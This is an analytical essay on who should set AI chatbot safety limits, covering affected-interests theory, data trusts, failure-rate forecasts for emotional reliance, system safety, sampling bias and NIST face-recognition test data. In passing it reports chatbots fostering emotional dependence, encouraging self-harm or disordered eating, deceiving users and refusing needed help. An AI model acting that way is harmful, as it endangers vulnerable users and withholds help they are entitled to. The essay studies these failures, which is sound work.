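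| Person | Affected by the standard | Subject to the developer's rules | Contributed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marek, whose chat the developer replays | Slightly: a strict model may refuse to help with his novel | Yes, as a user | Yes |
| Dana, whose friend relies on the model | Seriously, through her friend | No | No |
| Sofia, who refused the use of her data | Very seriously | Yes, as a user | No |

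If contribution were the only ground, Marek would get a say and Sofia wouldn't. She would have to give up her privacy to get one, even though her messages are private for the same reason the test matters to her. If subjection were the only ground, even on the loose reading, Marek and Sofia would have equal claims and Dana would have none. (Dana's friend may have mentioned her in a chat, which would make her a data contributor like Ines's brother, but she did no work she could ask to be paid for.) Being affected is the only ground that gives all three a claim, and it also explains why Sofia's is stronger than Marek's.

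Contributing data still matters for some decisions. Marek has a good claim to be asked whether the company may replay his chat, and Dana has none. But his contribution doesn't make him a better candidate to decide what counts as a harmful reply.

### Viljoen's relational account of data

Sofia's refusal keeps her messages out of the test, but a test built from other people's messages can still affect her. Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, builds a theory of data law on this point in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021). She argues that the law should move from individual rights over data to democratic institutions.

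According to Viljoen, companies collect data mainly to learn about populations, and much less to learn about the person who supplied it. For example, a developer might learn from thousands of chats that people who write short messages after midnight and mention a cancelled visit are more likely to be in danger. It could then have a new model treat Sofia as at risk when she writes such a message, though none of those chats were hers. Other people's data has revealed something about her. It also affects her life, because she has to talk to a model that the developer released after testing it on their chats.

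Viljoen calls such connections between people horizontal relations. People can't control these relations just by controlling their own data. Marek can permit the use of his chat and Sofia can refuse the use of hers, but neither can control what the company does to Sofia with what it learned from Marek.

In *Socializing Data Value* (2021), Viljoen extends the criticism to proposals for paying people for their data. She argues that laws giving people either control over their data or money for it treat each person separately, and so miss the point of collecting data, which is to relate people to one another. Lanier, Weyl and their colleagues give an example that illustrates her point. To show that online activity is work, they describe a user tagging an old friend in a picture of the friend's birthday. The user would be paid for adding the tag, even though it is information about the friend.

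Her theory also covers benefits. If a hundred thousand people let a developer use their chats to find replies that encourage self-harm, the model may become safer for Sofia and for Dana's friend, who gave nothing. People deciding only for themselves would have no particular reason to consider that benefit, but a collective body could, and it might conclude that the test should include more chats about self-harm than individuals would choose to share.

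This is also where her view conflicts most sharply with the consent view, because a collective body that can approve a use can approve it over somebody's objection. A developer could avoid the worst of the conflict by keeping Sofia's right to withhold her own messages, though the sample would then be less complete. The collective would decide only what her refusal can't settle, such as what counts as a harmful reply.

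Viljoen's premises show that somebody has to weigh the interests of everyone the data connects, but that could be an expert regulator rather than a democratic institution. Her case for democratic institutions also depends on a concern with equality, because she most wants to address harms in which the use of data creates or amplifies social inequality. If unequal power is part of the harm, an unaccountable body would leave part of that harm in place even if it made better decisions.

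### Trusts, cooperatives and commons

Collective decisions need an organisation to make them. In a data trust, people hand authority over their data to trustees, who act on their behalf. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation together and usually have one vote each. A data commons applies Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an undated essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says that members of a commons, unlike people in a trust, keep the authority themselves and go on using it for as long as the system runs.

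Any of the three could add what individual consent lacks. The trustees of a self-harm data trust could let a developer replay members' chats only if it agreed with them on what counts as a harmful reply and published the failure rate. Sofia might join such a trust, since she objected to the company's control of her messages and may not object to every use of them. Dana has no data to contribute, so the trust would represent only contributors unless its rules reserved seats for affected people like her.

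The OECD essay gives an example from Malawi, where researchers at New York University and local partners are building a system that lets people report crises by voice. Community governance councils are to oversee how the project handles data, when it updates the model and where it deploys the system. This role goes well beyond giving advice at the design stage. Control over updates matters especially, because if a council approved only the first version, updates would soon replace it with one the council had not approved.

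The essay describes this as an early experiment, so it can't show that such councils work. The researchers must pay for travel, translation and participants' time, which in Malawi costs more than AI projects usually budget for. Councils may also take too long when an emergency needs a quick decision. Age, gender and ethnicity influence who takes part and whose opinion counts. A chatbot company could afford the travel much more easily. But it would have a harder time finding a community that can meet, as the people of a district in Malawi can, because people who talk to a chatbot about self-harm often haven't told anyone else.

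### Whether the affected group has any limit

Dahl called the principle of affected interests very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also worried that it had opened Pandora's box. A Latin American friend had suggested to him, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. By the same logic, people in Malawi could claim a say over a chatbot that a company tests in California.

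Goodin accepts an even wider conclusion. Deciding which options to consider is a form of power, as is choosing among them. Almost anything could be on that agenda, so almost anyone could be affected. He writes that the principle, taken to its ideal limit, would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since that is impossible, he suggests international law under which affected people could claim compensation. Compensation is a poor substitute for a say in the self-harm test, because Dana's friend would receive it only after the harm.

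One reply is that including too many people does little damage. Goodin and Arrhenius explain that if people vote according to their interests, those whom a decision doesn't affect will stay at home or vote at random, and their votes will cancel out. They question whether people do vote according to their interests, and this looks especially doubtful for self-harm, on which people with no personal stake often hold strong moral opinions that wouldn't cancel out.

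It seems better to restrict which effects count. The Australian National University's *Thesis Proposal Review* describes a case where Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Her answer will affect Sherlock, but he surely gets no say in it. Similarly, a strict self-harm test might delay an AI company's release and cost an investor money, but that shouldn't give the investor a vote on the test. Only people whom the model's replies might seriously help or harm would then have a claim. That group is still large and has no clear boundary, but it is much smaller than everyone.

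*Defining the demos* (Saunders, 2012) rejects the approach altogether. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so we should ask what limits apply to their action and worry less about everyone it affects. On this view, Sofia doesn't need a vote on whether a chatbot may encourage her to hurt herself, because no company has the right to release a chatbot that does. This is persuasive for clear cases, but somebody still has to decide whether ending a conversation after giving a helpline number crosses the limit.

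### Unequal stakes

If the developer gives each affected person one vote, that might be unfair to those with the most to lose. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. The same person's vote could therefore count for more on one decision than on another.

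Suppose that on a panel of 100 people, ninety, like Marek, want a model that refuses less often, and ten, like Sofia, want one that is more careful. With equal votes, the ninety win. If each of the ten gets a weight of 12, they win by 120 to 90, but with a weight of 8 they lose by 80 to 90. So whoever sets the weights can decide the result, and people have a reason to exaggerate their stakes. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, which is mostly a critique, makes the related point that if participation rights rest on interests, it is far from obvious that they should be equal. That will trouble anyone who thinks political equality is central to democracy.

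Goodin and Arrhenius mention a cruder version that avoids the arithmetic by giving slightly affected people a right to petition and more seriously affected people a vote. In the test, Marek could comment on the draft definition, while Sofia and Dana could help choose representatives who must agree to it. Someone would still have to decide who belongs in each group, but that is easier than defending the difference between a weight of 8 and a weight of 12.

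### Small contributions and private companies

One problem with the claim that contributing data earns people a say is that each person contributes very little. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations. If the collection were worth a million dollars to OpenAI, an equal share for each conversation would be 77 cents, and removing any one conversation would change nothing. It seems odd that so small a contribution could entitle Marek to a share in a decision about other people's safety.

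Supporters reply that contributors should make the claim together, as a union does. But a data strike would work poorly against safety tests, because the tests need only a sample. At the rate found for GPT-5.4, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 225 cases of emotional reliance. If a random half of the contributors withdrew, about 112 cases would remain, and the typical sampling error would rise from roughly 7% of the estimate to roughly 9%, which a developer could accept. A strike by the loneliest users would damage the forecast far more, but it might also hurt the strikers, since the company would know less about how the model responds to them.

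Many people will feel that this view confuses a company with a state. Himmelreich's doubt that AI needs this kind of legitimation applies more strongly to a product people can stop using. Even Goodin thinks democracy must respect privacy, and would not let everyone who might be affected decide how people live or how a business runs internally.

But a decision isn't part of a business's internal operations just because the business makes it in private. A factory may arrange its own shifts, but the people downstream have a legitimate interest in what it puts in the river. The acceptable rate of harmful replies is more like the discharge than the shifts. The freedom to leave also doesn't help Dana much, because she never signed up. She could ask her friend to stop using the chatbot, but she can't cancel her friend's account.

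This reply refutes the claim that the standard is purely the company's business, but it doesn't show that affected people must have seats inside the company. A public agency required to negotiate the definition with them could satisfy their claim to a share in the decision just as well, and would cover every developer at once.

### Beginning with the most affected

Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, proposes starting with the people most likely to be harmed because of their identity, job or economic position, since nobody can include everyone. She accepts that they won't represent the whole public, but argues that they will ask for specific changes that a developer can act on, and that these changes will protect everyone else too.

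She contrasts this with citizens' assemblies, which draw a random sample of the public and look for a defensible decision through discussion. In these assemblies, people with little at stake may dilute the concerns of those with a lot. If one adult in twenty had a history of self-harm, a random assembly of 100 would include about five such people, and the other 95 could outvote them on every point. If the process began with the most affected, those five, or fifty people like them, would write the first draft, and the wider public would comment on it afterwards.

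Young admits that the methods she favours are hard to apply to commercial AI, which reaches countless communities worldwide. These methods depend on lasting partnerships, often between researchers and local organisations, and tend to produce small systems built for one community's needs, whereas a general chatbot has one set of safety tests for all the communities it reaches.

People seriously affected by the same harm can also want opposite things. Sofia may want the model to keep talking, because getting a helpline number and then silence has felt like being shut out. Dana may want it to stop and send her friend to a human being. Someone who lost a brother to self-harm may want chatbots not to discuss the subject at all. Giving these people priority keeps the 95 from outweighing them, but they still have to settle the definition among themselves. Whichever definition they choose will also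 apply to people like Marek, so the promise that their changes protect everyone else can't always be kept.

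## Whether an accurate forecast is enough to call a system safe

Sofia and Dana want opposite things from the same chatbot, but both would like to know how a new version will behave before the company releases it. Williams and colleagues see the ability to predict this as a natural benchmark of how well developers understand their systems. Critics object that even if a developer predicted every failure correctly, the most important questions would remain open. Someone would still have to choose which failures to count, how to define them and how many to accept. The forecast also wouldn't settle who should bear the harm, or what the company owes those people afterwards.

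### The error in the emotional reliance forecast

GPT-5.2 produced 12.6 cases of emotional reliance per 100,000 replies in real use. Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 32.1, about three times the forecast. Only two of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were further off. Assuming the rate would stay at 12.6 would have been slightly more accurate, too low by a factor of about 2.5.

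The forecast of 10.6 was slightly better than the old rate, but the difference could easily be chance if the forecast rested on about 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations the study used. With that many replies, the two rates correspond to about 21 and 25 cases. The rise to 32.1, or about 225 cases in the GPT-5.4 sample, is unlikely to be chance.

This forecast can't have misled anyone into releasing GPT-5.4, because the team filed the final version after the launch. A perfect test environment would have kept every error within a factor of about 2.5, which would have raised the figure for emotional reliance to at least about 13. Some of the remaining error may come from the conversations. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 had written all the earlier replies, and GPT-5.4 wrote only the last one. In real use, GPT-5.4 wrote the earlier replies too, and if they were warmer, people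 may have confided in it more.

### Release rules for a perfect forecast

Even if the engineers had solved all this and forecast exactly 32.1, a manager would still have to decide whether to release the model. The three rules in this table are invented, because Williams and colleagues set no acceptable limit.

| Invented rule | If the forecast is 10.6 | If the forecast is 32.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the previous model's 12.6 | Release | Hold back |
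| No more than 50 per 100,000 replies | Release | Release |
| No more than 5 per 100,000 replies | Hold back | Hold back |

With a perfect forecast of 32.1, the "no worse than before" rule blocks the release, but the ceiling of 50 permits it. The forecasting error changes the manager's decision only under the first rule, not under either ceiling.

The "no worse than before" rule protects people from an update that harms them more than the model they were used to. It also fits what Williams and colleagues call the simplest question for deployment decisions, whether a failure will become more or less common. But the rule allows the previous rate to continue, however high it was. If GPT-5.2 had produced 40 cases per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed with no change to its own rate.

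The rule would also be very hard to satisfy for every failure at once. Thirteen of the 20 failures became more common with GPT-5.4, though some increased only slightly. Presenting uncertain information as certain, for example, went from 244.0 to 246.8. Williams and colleagues also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the running product complicate that comparison. Whoever picks the weeks that count as "before" could therefore sometimes decide the result.

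A ceiling avoids the baseline problem and forces the developer to say openly how many failures it will accept. But the developer must justify a ceiling of 50 rather than 20, and 50 would allow emotional reliance to almost quadruple from 12.6.

Real forecasts are imperfect, so a cautious developer would leave a margin. If it multiplied each forecast by three, the size of the error for emotional reliance, a forecast of 32.1 would become about 96. That exceeds the ceiling of 50, so a release that would otherwise have passed would be blocked. The size of the margin depends on whose losses the developer cares more about avoiding. The researchers' usual measure of error treats forecasts of 10.6 and about 97 as equally wrong when the real rate is 32.1. But a forecast that is too high hurts the company by delaying the release needlessly, while one that is too low hurts users.

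The pulse oximeters that missed low oxygen in Black patients are a precedent for knowingly accepting an error. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI with older technologies that failed, and note that earlier studies had deemed this error acceptable. At least some researchers had therefore measured the problem and accepted a risk that fell on other people. The US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert only in 2021.

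### Choices behind the number

None of the 20 categories covers replies that are needlessly cold or refuse legitimate help. A developer could therefore bring the rate of emotional reliance close to zero by making the model curt with anyone who sounds lonely. The published figures would show only an improvement, even though Ines might be worse off.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a similar complaint about the International AI Safety Report. He points out that the 96 experts who wrote it listed risks without discussing how complete the list was or how they had agreed on it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a very broad definition of AI safety that covers every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. That definition is reasonable, but no developer can test for everything, so someone still has to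 set priorities.

The definition of each failure matters just as much. Suppose OpenAI broadened its definition of emotional reliance to include any reply that offers company without mentioning other people, and GPT-5.2 then scored 80 and GPT-5.4 scored 90 (both numbers are invented). The models' replies would be the same, and a forecast could be perfect under either definition. But both models would now exceed the ceiling of 50, and the score would rise by an eighth from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 instead of nearly tripling.

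Kroll and colleagues describe a case in which developers predicted the wrong thing. A healthcare model in the United States used patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers were explicitly concerned about bias. More accurate cost predictions would not have corrected this.

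A rate per 100,000 replies also gives little information about who is harmed. The roughly 225 failing replies could have gone to 225 people once each or to 20 people repeatedly. Even if the developer knew who these people were, it would have to decide what to do for them. If it has de-identified the data by removing account links, it can't easily warn the people who received those replies.

The need for a remedy is clearest where a system's mistakes have legal consequences. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after using a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. Dobbe argues that the design should have accounted for what a wrong accusation does to a family, and that people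 needed proper ways to contest one. Even if officials had perfectly predicted the number of false accusations, the families would still have had no adequate way to contest them.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Dobbe's alternative comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around aircraft and other dangerous technologies. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who operate it, the organisation that runs it and the institutions that regulate it. He draws on seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field.

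Her first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe gives an example of each. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because new measurements correct them and pilots know how to respond to sudden changes. A facial recognition system may work perfectly and still be dangerous if its owner uses it to persecute a minority.

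A component that is safe in one setting can fail in another. As Kroll and colleagues recount, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it could go into the 737 MAX. But the new version differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about, and fatal crashes followed.

System safety engineers therefore start from hazards, meaning conditions that will lead to an accident if the surroundings are bad enough. They ask what would keep the system out of those conditions, and put less weight on how probable each failure is. Dobbe lists four things that whoever controls a system needs, and they can be applied to loneliness:

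1. A goal, including limits the system must respect. For example, nobody should keep withdrawing from family and friends because of the chatbot without anyone noticing.
2. A way to act. The company could change how the model replies, or have it suggest a break.
3. A way to observe what is happening. A grader that judges one reply can't see that Ines has stopped calling her brother.
4. A working model of the process. If the company doesn't understand how dependence develops, it may suggest a break too late, or so often that people ignore it.

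Dobbe discusses a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay engaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, but also found that Tesla's design let the driver rely too much on the automation and stop attending to the road for long periods. Similarly, a notice that a chatbot can't replace friends may do little to prevent overreliance if the product makes it easy to talk to nobody else.

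The organisation is also part of the system, because people can make an accurate prediction and fail to act on it. Before the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below the range the rockets were designed for. At Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. According to Kroll and colleagues, the risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

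Kroll and colleagues describe the "error budget", a practice that makes bad news harder to ignore. Engineers who keep large websites running often work with a limit on failures that managers accept in advance. If the service exceeds the limit, the team delays new features. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they must then accept a formal review. An AI developer could likewise commit to a ceiling on emotional reliance before anyone has seen the forecast for the next model.

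But error budgets work partly because website owners lose money when their sites are down. A chatbot company doesn't obviously lose money when people become attached to its product, and it may even gain. Kroll and colleagues think where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment has to come from outside the firm, for example through regulation.

System safety is harder to apply to a general chatbot than to an aircraft, because everyone agrees that a plane must not crash, but people disagree about how much time a lonely person should spend talking to a machine. Dobbe accepts part of this difficulty and concludes that for many safety-critical uses it makes more sense to build something simpler than a general-purpose model. That advice doesn't help much in Ines's case, since she is already using a general-purpose model.

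System safety also does not settle who should choose the goal. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, raised this problem in the title of their *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?" According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they argued against a narrow technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which considers the risks of AI within the social systems around it.

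Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting, co-organised by Lazar, that brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups and acknowledged that their precise role is still an open question.

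### Measuring what happens to people

Several researchers want evaluators to look beyond a model's replies to what happens in people's lives. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, such as whether a reply is accurate or toxic, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of using AI. Most benchmarks for generative AI test one question and one answer at a time, so they measure only first-order effects. They also rarely define what counts as "adequate" performance for a given policy. Schwartz and colleagues recommend field tests of ordinary use alongside red-teaming, and want evaluators and the people concerned to agree at the start on what the test is for.

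Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, develop that first stage. In context specification, evaluators ask the people concerned what matters to them, turn the answers into defined things to measure, and decide what evidence each one requires. For the loneliness test, part of the result might look like this invented example:

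| Concern | What to measure | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| "My sister hardly calls me any more" | Withdrawal from family | Surveys of users over several months |
| "It makes me feel guilty when I log off" | Manipulation | Replies to test conversations |
| "It sends me away when I'm upset" | Needless refusal | Test replies, then interviews with users |

A deployment simulation could supply much of the evidence for the second and third rows, but not for the first. Holmes and colleagues make the same point about over-reliance at work. Tests run entirely on a computer won't be enough to detect whether people lean on a tool because they are short of time.

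Holmes and colleagues haven't yet shown that context specification produces better tests. Their only example is a hypothetical railway company that wants to screen job applicants with AI, and they acknowledge that it can't replace evidence from real organisations. The example also shows how easily the people most at risk can be left out. The company interviews its HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. It identifies applicants as an affected group, but the sample summary lists only HR screeners, a hiring manager and an operations representative as stakeholders. Context specification is also meant for organisations that adopt AI tools, so a company whose chatbot people use alone at home would first have to find those people.

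### What outsiders can do with a forecast

Williams and colleagues present their method as a supplement to traditional evaluations, which are still needed to catch very rare failures. They don't claim that forecasting is enough to ensure safety, and their method allows someone else to set the limit.

The best argument for publishing a forecast is that anyone can compare it with the published result. A company that forecasts 10.6 and then reports 32.1 has to explain the difference, whereas nobody can show that it has broken a promise to take emotional reliance seriously. Critics can point to the near-tripling only because the researchers published all three numbers, including the one that made their method look bad.

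A forecast can also reveal possible problems before anyone uses the new model. Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot isolates people have to let people use it, perhaps for months, and some may be harmed in the meantime. A simulation can't measure isolation, but if it predicts that replies encouraging dependence will triple, the company can investigate before the release.

Most of the alternatives need this kind of measurement anyway. A manager can't enforce an error budget without counting errors, and a regulator who sets a ceiling needs a way to tell before release whether a model is likely to stay under it. Kroll and colleagues themselves say good model performance is necessary for responsible design, though not enough to establish safety. The critics have shown that a forecast isn't enough, but not that developers should stop making them.

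How much outsiders can do with forecasts depends on what the company lets them see. It can leave out a category or publish a number that nobody else can check. Outsiders can use donated chats for a rough check. Williams and colleagues repeated their WildChat forecasts without giving the grader access to the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't read. For failures such as deception, the forecasts were off by a factor of 3.1 on average, compared with 2.5 when the grader could read the reasoning, though the difference could have been chance. With errors that large, an outside group could probably catch a company that claimed a rate of 10 when the truth was 100, but probably not one that claimed 20 when the truth was 32.

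### Whether participation would produce better limits

Someone has to choose the limit, and Kroll and colleagues object to leaving such questions to an unrepresentative elite of technical developers. But they also want to give experts in system safety and in how technology interacts with society more authority, and those experts could work for a regulator that never consulted anyone like Ines. Kroll and colleagues think participation can reveal safety problems, but only if the organisation around it is set up to act on them.

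None of these writers compares limits chosen by affected people with limits chosen by developers or regulators, so the claim that participation would produce better limits remains untested. It isn't clear whether participation would raise or lower them. Someone who lost touch with her family because of a chatbot might insist on no more than 5 cases per 100,000 replies, while someone who has nobody else to talk to might accept 100 if the alternative were a colder model.

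If a group had chosen 5, blocking GPT-5.4 would not have been enough, because GPT-5.2, the model already in use, was at 12.6 and would also have failed. The group would have had to decide whether to withdraw GPT-5.2 from people who relied on it or let them keep using it until the company built a better model.

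## Whether the people in the data are the people at risk

The company would use a sample of conversations to check a model against whatever limit a group chose for emotional reliance. If few of those conversations came from people who rely on a chatbot for companionship, the model could stay under the limit and still harm them. Williams and colleagues built their sample to represent production traffic. That gives more weight to people who send more messages, who aren't necessarily the people most at risk.

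### Who the main study left out

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their figures best represent the traffic that was left after filtering. They don't report who sent that traffic, so the right-hand column of this table is inference.

| What the study left out | Whom this probably removed |
|---|---|
| Chats of users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvements | People with something to hide or fear, such as Sofia, and people who know a lot about privacy |
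| Temporary Chats | People who share a device, such as a teenager hiding a chat from her parents or a woman hiding one from a violent partner |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Employees of large organisations, and the patients, customers and job applicants they write about |
| API traffic, from software that other companies build on OpenAI's models | Users of companion or tutoring apps, some of whom don't know whose model is answering |
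| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Programmers, and people who depend on the software they write |
| Conversations with file attachments | People who need help with a hospital letter or a benefits decision, and blind people who ask what a photo shows |
| Every model except the "Thinking" versions | People who never change the default model, probably including many who don't pay |

The study also excluded all models except those in the GPT-5 series that reason at length before they answer, so the researchers could not have drawn Ines's message unless one of those models had been answering her.

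Some of these guesses may be wrong. People who switch off data use may mostly be cautious professionals with little at stake, and if so, their absence from the data would hide few failures. OpenAI could ask a sample of them why they switched it off.

Checking the forecast after release can't reveal the problem, because the team measured the real rate on the same filtered traffic. If a model encouraged dependence in 10 of every 100,000 ordinary replies and 50 of every 100,000 replies in Temporary Chats, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would look perfect because the filter excludes Temporary Chats.

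All of the GPT-5.4 conversations date from 12 to 26 March 2026, so a failure that mostly affects people who are alone at Christmas would be hard to find in them.

OpenAI could include attachments by improving its software, but Sofia chose to be excluded. To learn about people like her, the company would have to use other methods, such as paying volunteers with similar experiences to write test conversations.

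People who don't use ChatGPT are missing altogether. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, found that 34% of US adults had ever used it. The share was 58% among adults under 30 and 10% among those aged 65 or over. Later that year, *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by economists at OpenAI and several universities, reported that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all adults' messages. Use has grown since, so the age gap may have narrowed. The study also left out people who had opted out of training and anyone who gave an age under 18, so it can't describe some of the people the safety test misses.

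A retired man who has never used a chatbot can still lose his savings to a swindler who used one to write a convincing letter. If OpenAI replays the swindler's conversation with the chatbot in a safety test, the swindler is the data contributor, and the retired man appears in it only as the target, if at all.

### How sampling weights people

Williams and colleagues gave every eligible message the same chance of selection, so someone who sent 200 of them counts 100 times as much as someone who sent two.

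Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 900 send two messages each and 100 send 200 each. The heavy users account for 20,000 of the 21,800 messages, or about 92%. Suppose also that the model fails light users in 1% of its replies, perhaps because they explain less about themselves, and heavy users in 0.1%. It would fail about 38 times, 18 with light users and 20 with heavy ones, which is 0.17% of replies. If the developer instead averaged each person's failure rate, the result would be 0.91%, more than five times as high.

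Both figures are correct. The lower one measures how often the model fails, and the higher one measures how well it treats the average user. Giving heavy users extra weight may help when testing for emotional reliance, since someone who talks to a chatbot most evenings sends many messages. But it gives little weight to the person who writes once, in a crisis, and never comes back. To weight people equally, the developer would need to know which messages came from the same account, so it would have to draw the sample before removing the account links.

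### A failure that affects one small group

Suppose people recovering from an eating disorder send 0.5% of all messages. A new model has begun to congratulate them on skipping meals, which no existing failure category covers, and it does so in one of every 1,000 replies to them. Across all traffic, the rate is

0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

A sample of 700,000 replies would contain 3.5 cases on average. Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would catch a new failure if the sample contained ten cases, and the chance of reaching ten is about 1 in 300. The audit might still detect the failure from three or four cases, but not reliably. The rate is also right at the limit of what OpenAI says the method can measure.

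For people recovering from an eating disorder, the failure would be nearly as common as disallowed sexual content was across all GPT-5.4 traffic (110.2 per 100,000 replies). That was the most frequent of the 11 kinds of disallowed content in the study. Averaged over everyone, the failure would occur in 0.5 of every 100,000 replies, a lower rate than for any of the 20 categories. If the service sent 100 million replies a day, people in this group would experience the failure 500 times a day, and no one else would.

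A larger sample would help, but the developer would need two million replies to expect ten cases, and about four million to be nearly sure of getting at least ten.

### Oversampling, and who chooses the groups

Oversampling is more efficient. The developer draws more messages from a small group than its share of traffic, then corrects for this when it calculates the overall rate. A proportional sample of 700,000 would include 3,500 messages from people recovering from an eating disorder. If the developer drew 70,000 of the 700,000 from this group instead, it would expect 70 cases among them. In the overall rate, it would count each of those messages as one twentieth of a message and every other message as slightly more than one, so the estimate would still be 1 in 200,000. The estimates for everyone else would be only about 5% less precise.

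Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that future work could skew the sample towards conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correct for the skew. That could reveal many rare failures, but it depends on a good guess about where the model will fail. For example, a developer that doesn't think of eating disorders as a risk won't know to look for failures in those conversations, and will miss them however good its statistics are.

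Before anyone can oversample at-risk groups, someone has to choose the groups. The developer then has to find their messages. To find people with eating disorders, for example, it could ask users about their health, which many would resent. It could also have a model guess from their chats, but that would create a list of people who probably have an eating disorder, and the list would miss those who never mention food. Recruiting volunteers is safer, though they may differ from people who don't volunteer.

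Testers often report results for whichever groups existing records identify. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, tests face-recognition software from companies around the world. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* summarises how the software's error rates vary by age, sex and race. For mugshots, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, reported accuracy for black women, black men, white women and white men, the four groups they could identify from the records that came with the photographs. Such breakdowns are useful because a single average would hide differences in accuracy between demographic groups, which NIST found in 2019 for most of the algorithms it tested. But someone with burn scars or a paralysed face can't look up how well the software works for people like them.

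### Photographs of abused children, visa applicants and people under arrest

NIST's tests have nearly the opposite problem from OpenAI's. They often include the people governments will use the software on, but nobody asked them.

In March 2019 Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont used public documents and records released under the Freedom of Information Act to describe in Slate where the photographs came from. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*, they found that NIST's programme used images of exploited children, visa applicants from Mexico and elsewhere, and people who had been arrested, some of them now dead. None of these people had consented. In one set of mugshots, which police had taken before any trial and the FBI had supplied, 47.5% of the photographs showed Black people, who make up 12.6%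 of the American population. The pattern of arrests had in effect oversampled Black people, though no one had chosen this for the test.

The images of children came from a test called CHEXIA-FACE, which NIST ran for the Department of Homeland Security. *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) describes them as illegal pornographic pictures and videos from devices that investigators had seized. The children ranged from infants to adolescents, and most of the images showed coercion, abuse or sexual activity. Police wanted software that could recognise known victims and suspects and detect new ones. Universities and companies anywhere in the world could enter for free (NIST, 2015). They never received the images. They sent finished software to NIST, whose staff ran it and returned a score card that could help the developers improve it.

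There is a good argument for testing on such images, because software that works on adults facing a camera can fail on a child who is turned away or half hidden. In the results that Grother and colleagues published in March 2020, an algorithm from the company Ever AI Paravision failed to match two mugshots of the same person 0.36% of the time. On the images of exploited children, it failed 26.7% of the time, even at a setting that allowed a thousand times as many false matches. Only one algorithm did better on those images. If NIST had tested only on mugshots, police could have relied on software that misses more than a quarter of the matches they need.

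NIST replied to the three researchers that other agencies had collected the data for their own missions and that the images of children had stayed at Homeland Security. It said it used other agencies' datasets "in accordance with Human Subject Protection review and applicable regulations". Grother and Ngan promised in their plan that the software would run only on NIST's machines. This is consistent with NIST's reply if those machines were on Homeland Security's premises.

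The reply offers reassurance about who could see the images but doesn't address the complaint about consent. By 2020 NIST's own research protection office had reviewed the project and decided it was not "human subjects research" under the Common Rule, so the rule's consent requirements didn't apply. A NIST representative also told Scientific American that mugshots and visa, immigration and border photographs go through human-subject, legal and privacy reviews before other agencies share them. At that point NIST was using more than 18 million images of over eight million people. These reviews all take place inside the government, and none requires anyone to hear from the people in the photographs.

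Less has changed since then than one might expect from the criticism. NIST has renamed the programme the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and now publishes the breakdown by age, sex and race. In March 2020 NIST was still scoring software on the images of exploited children, though infrequently. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* lists visa and border photographs among the test categories in January 2026. In August 2026 the face recognition vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised first place in NIST's mugshot tests, the largest of which used a gallery of 12 million identities. People can learn more from the new breakdown about how the software treats them, but it doesn't give them a say in the test.

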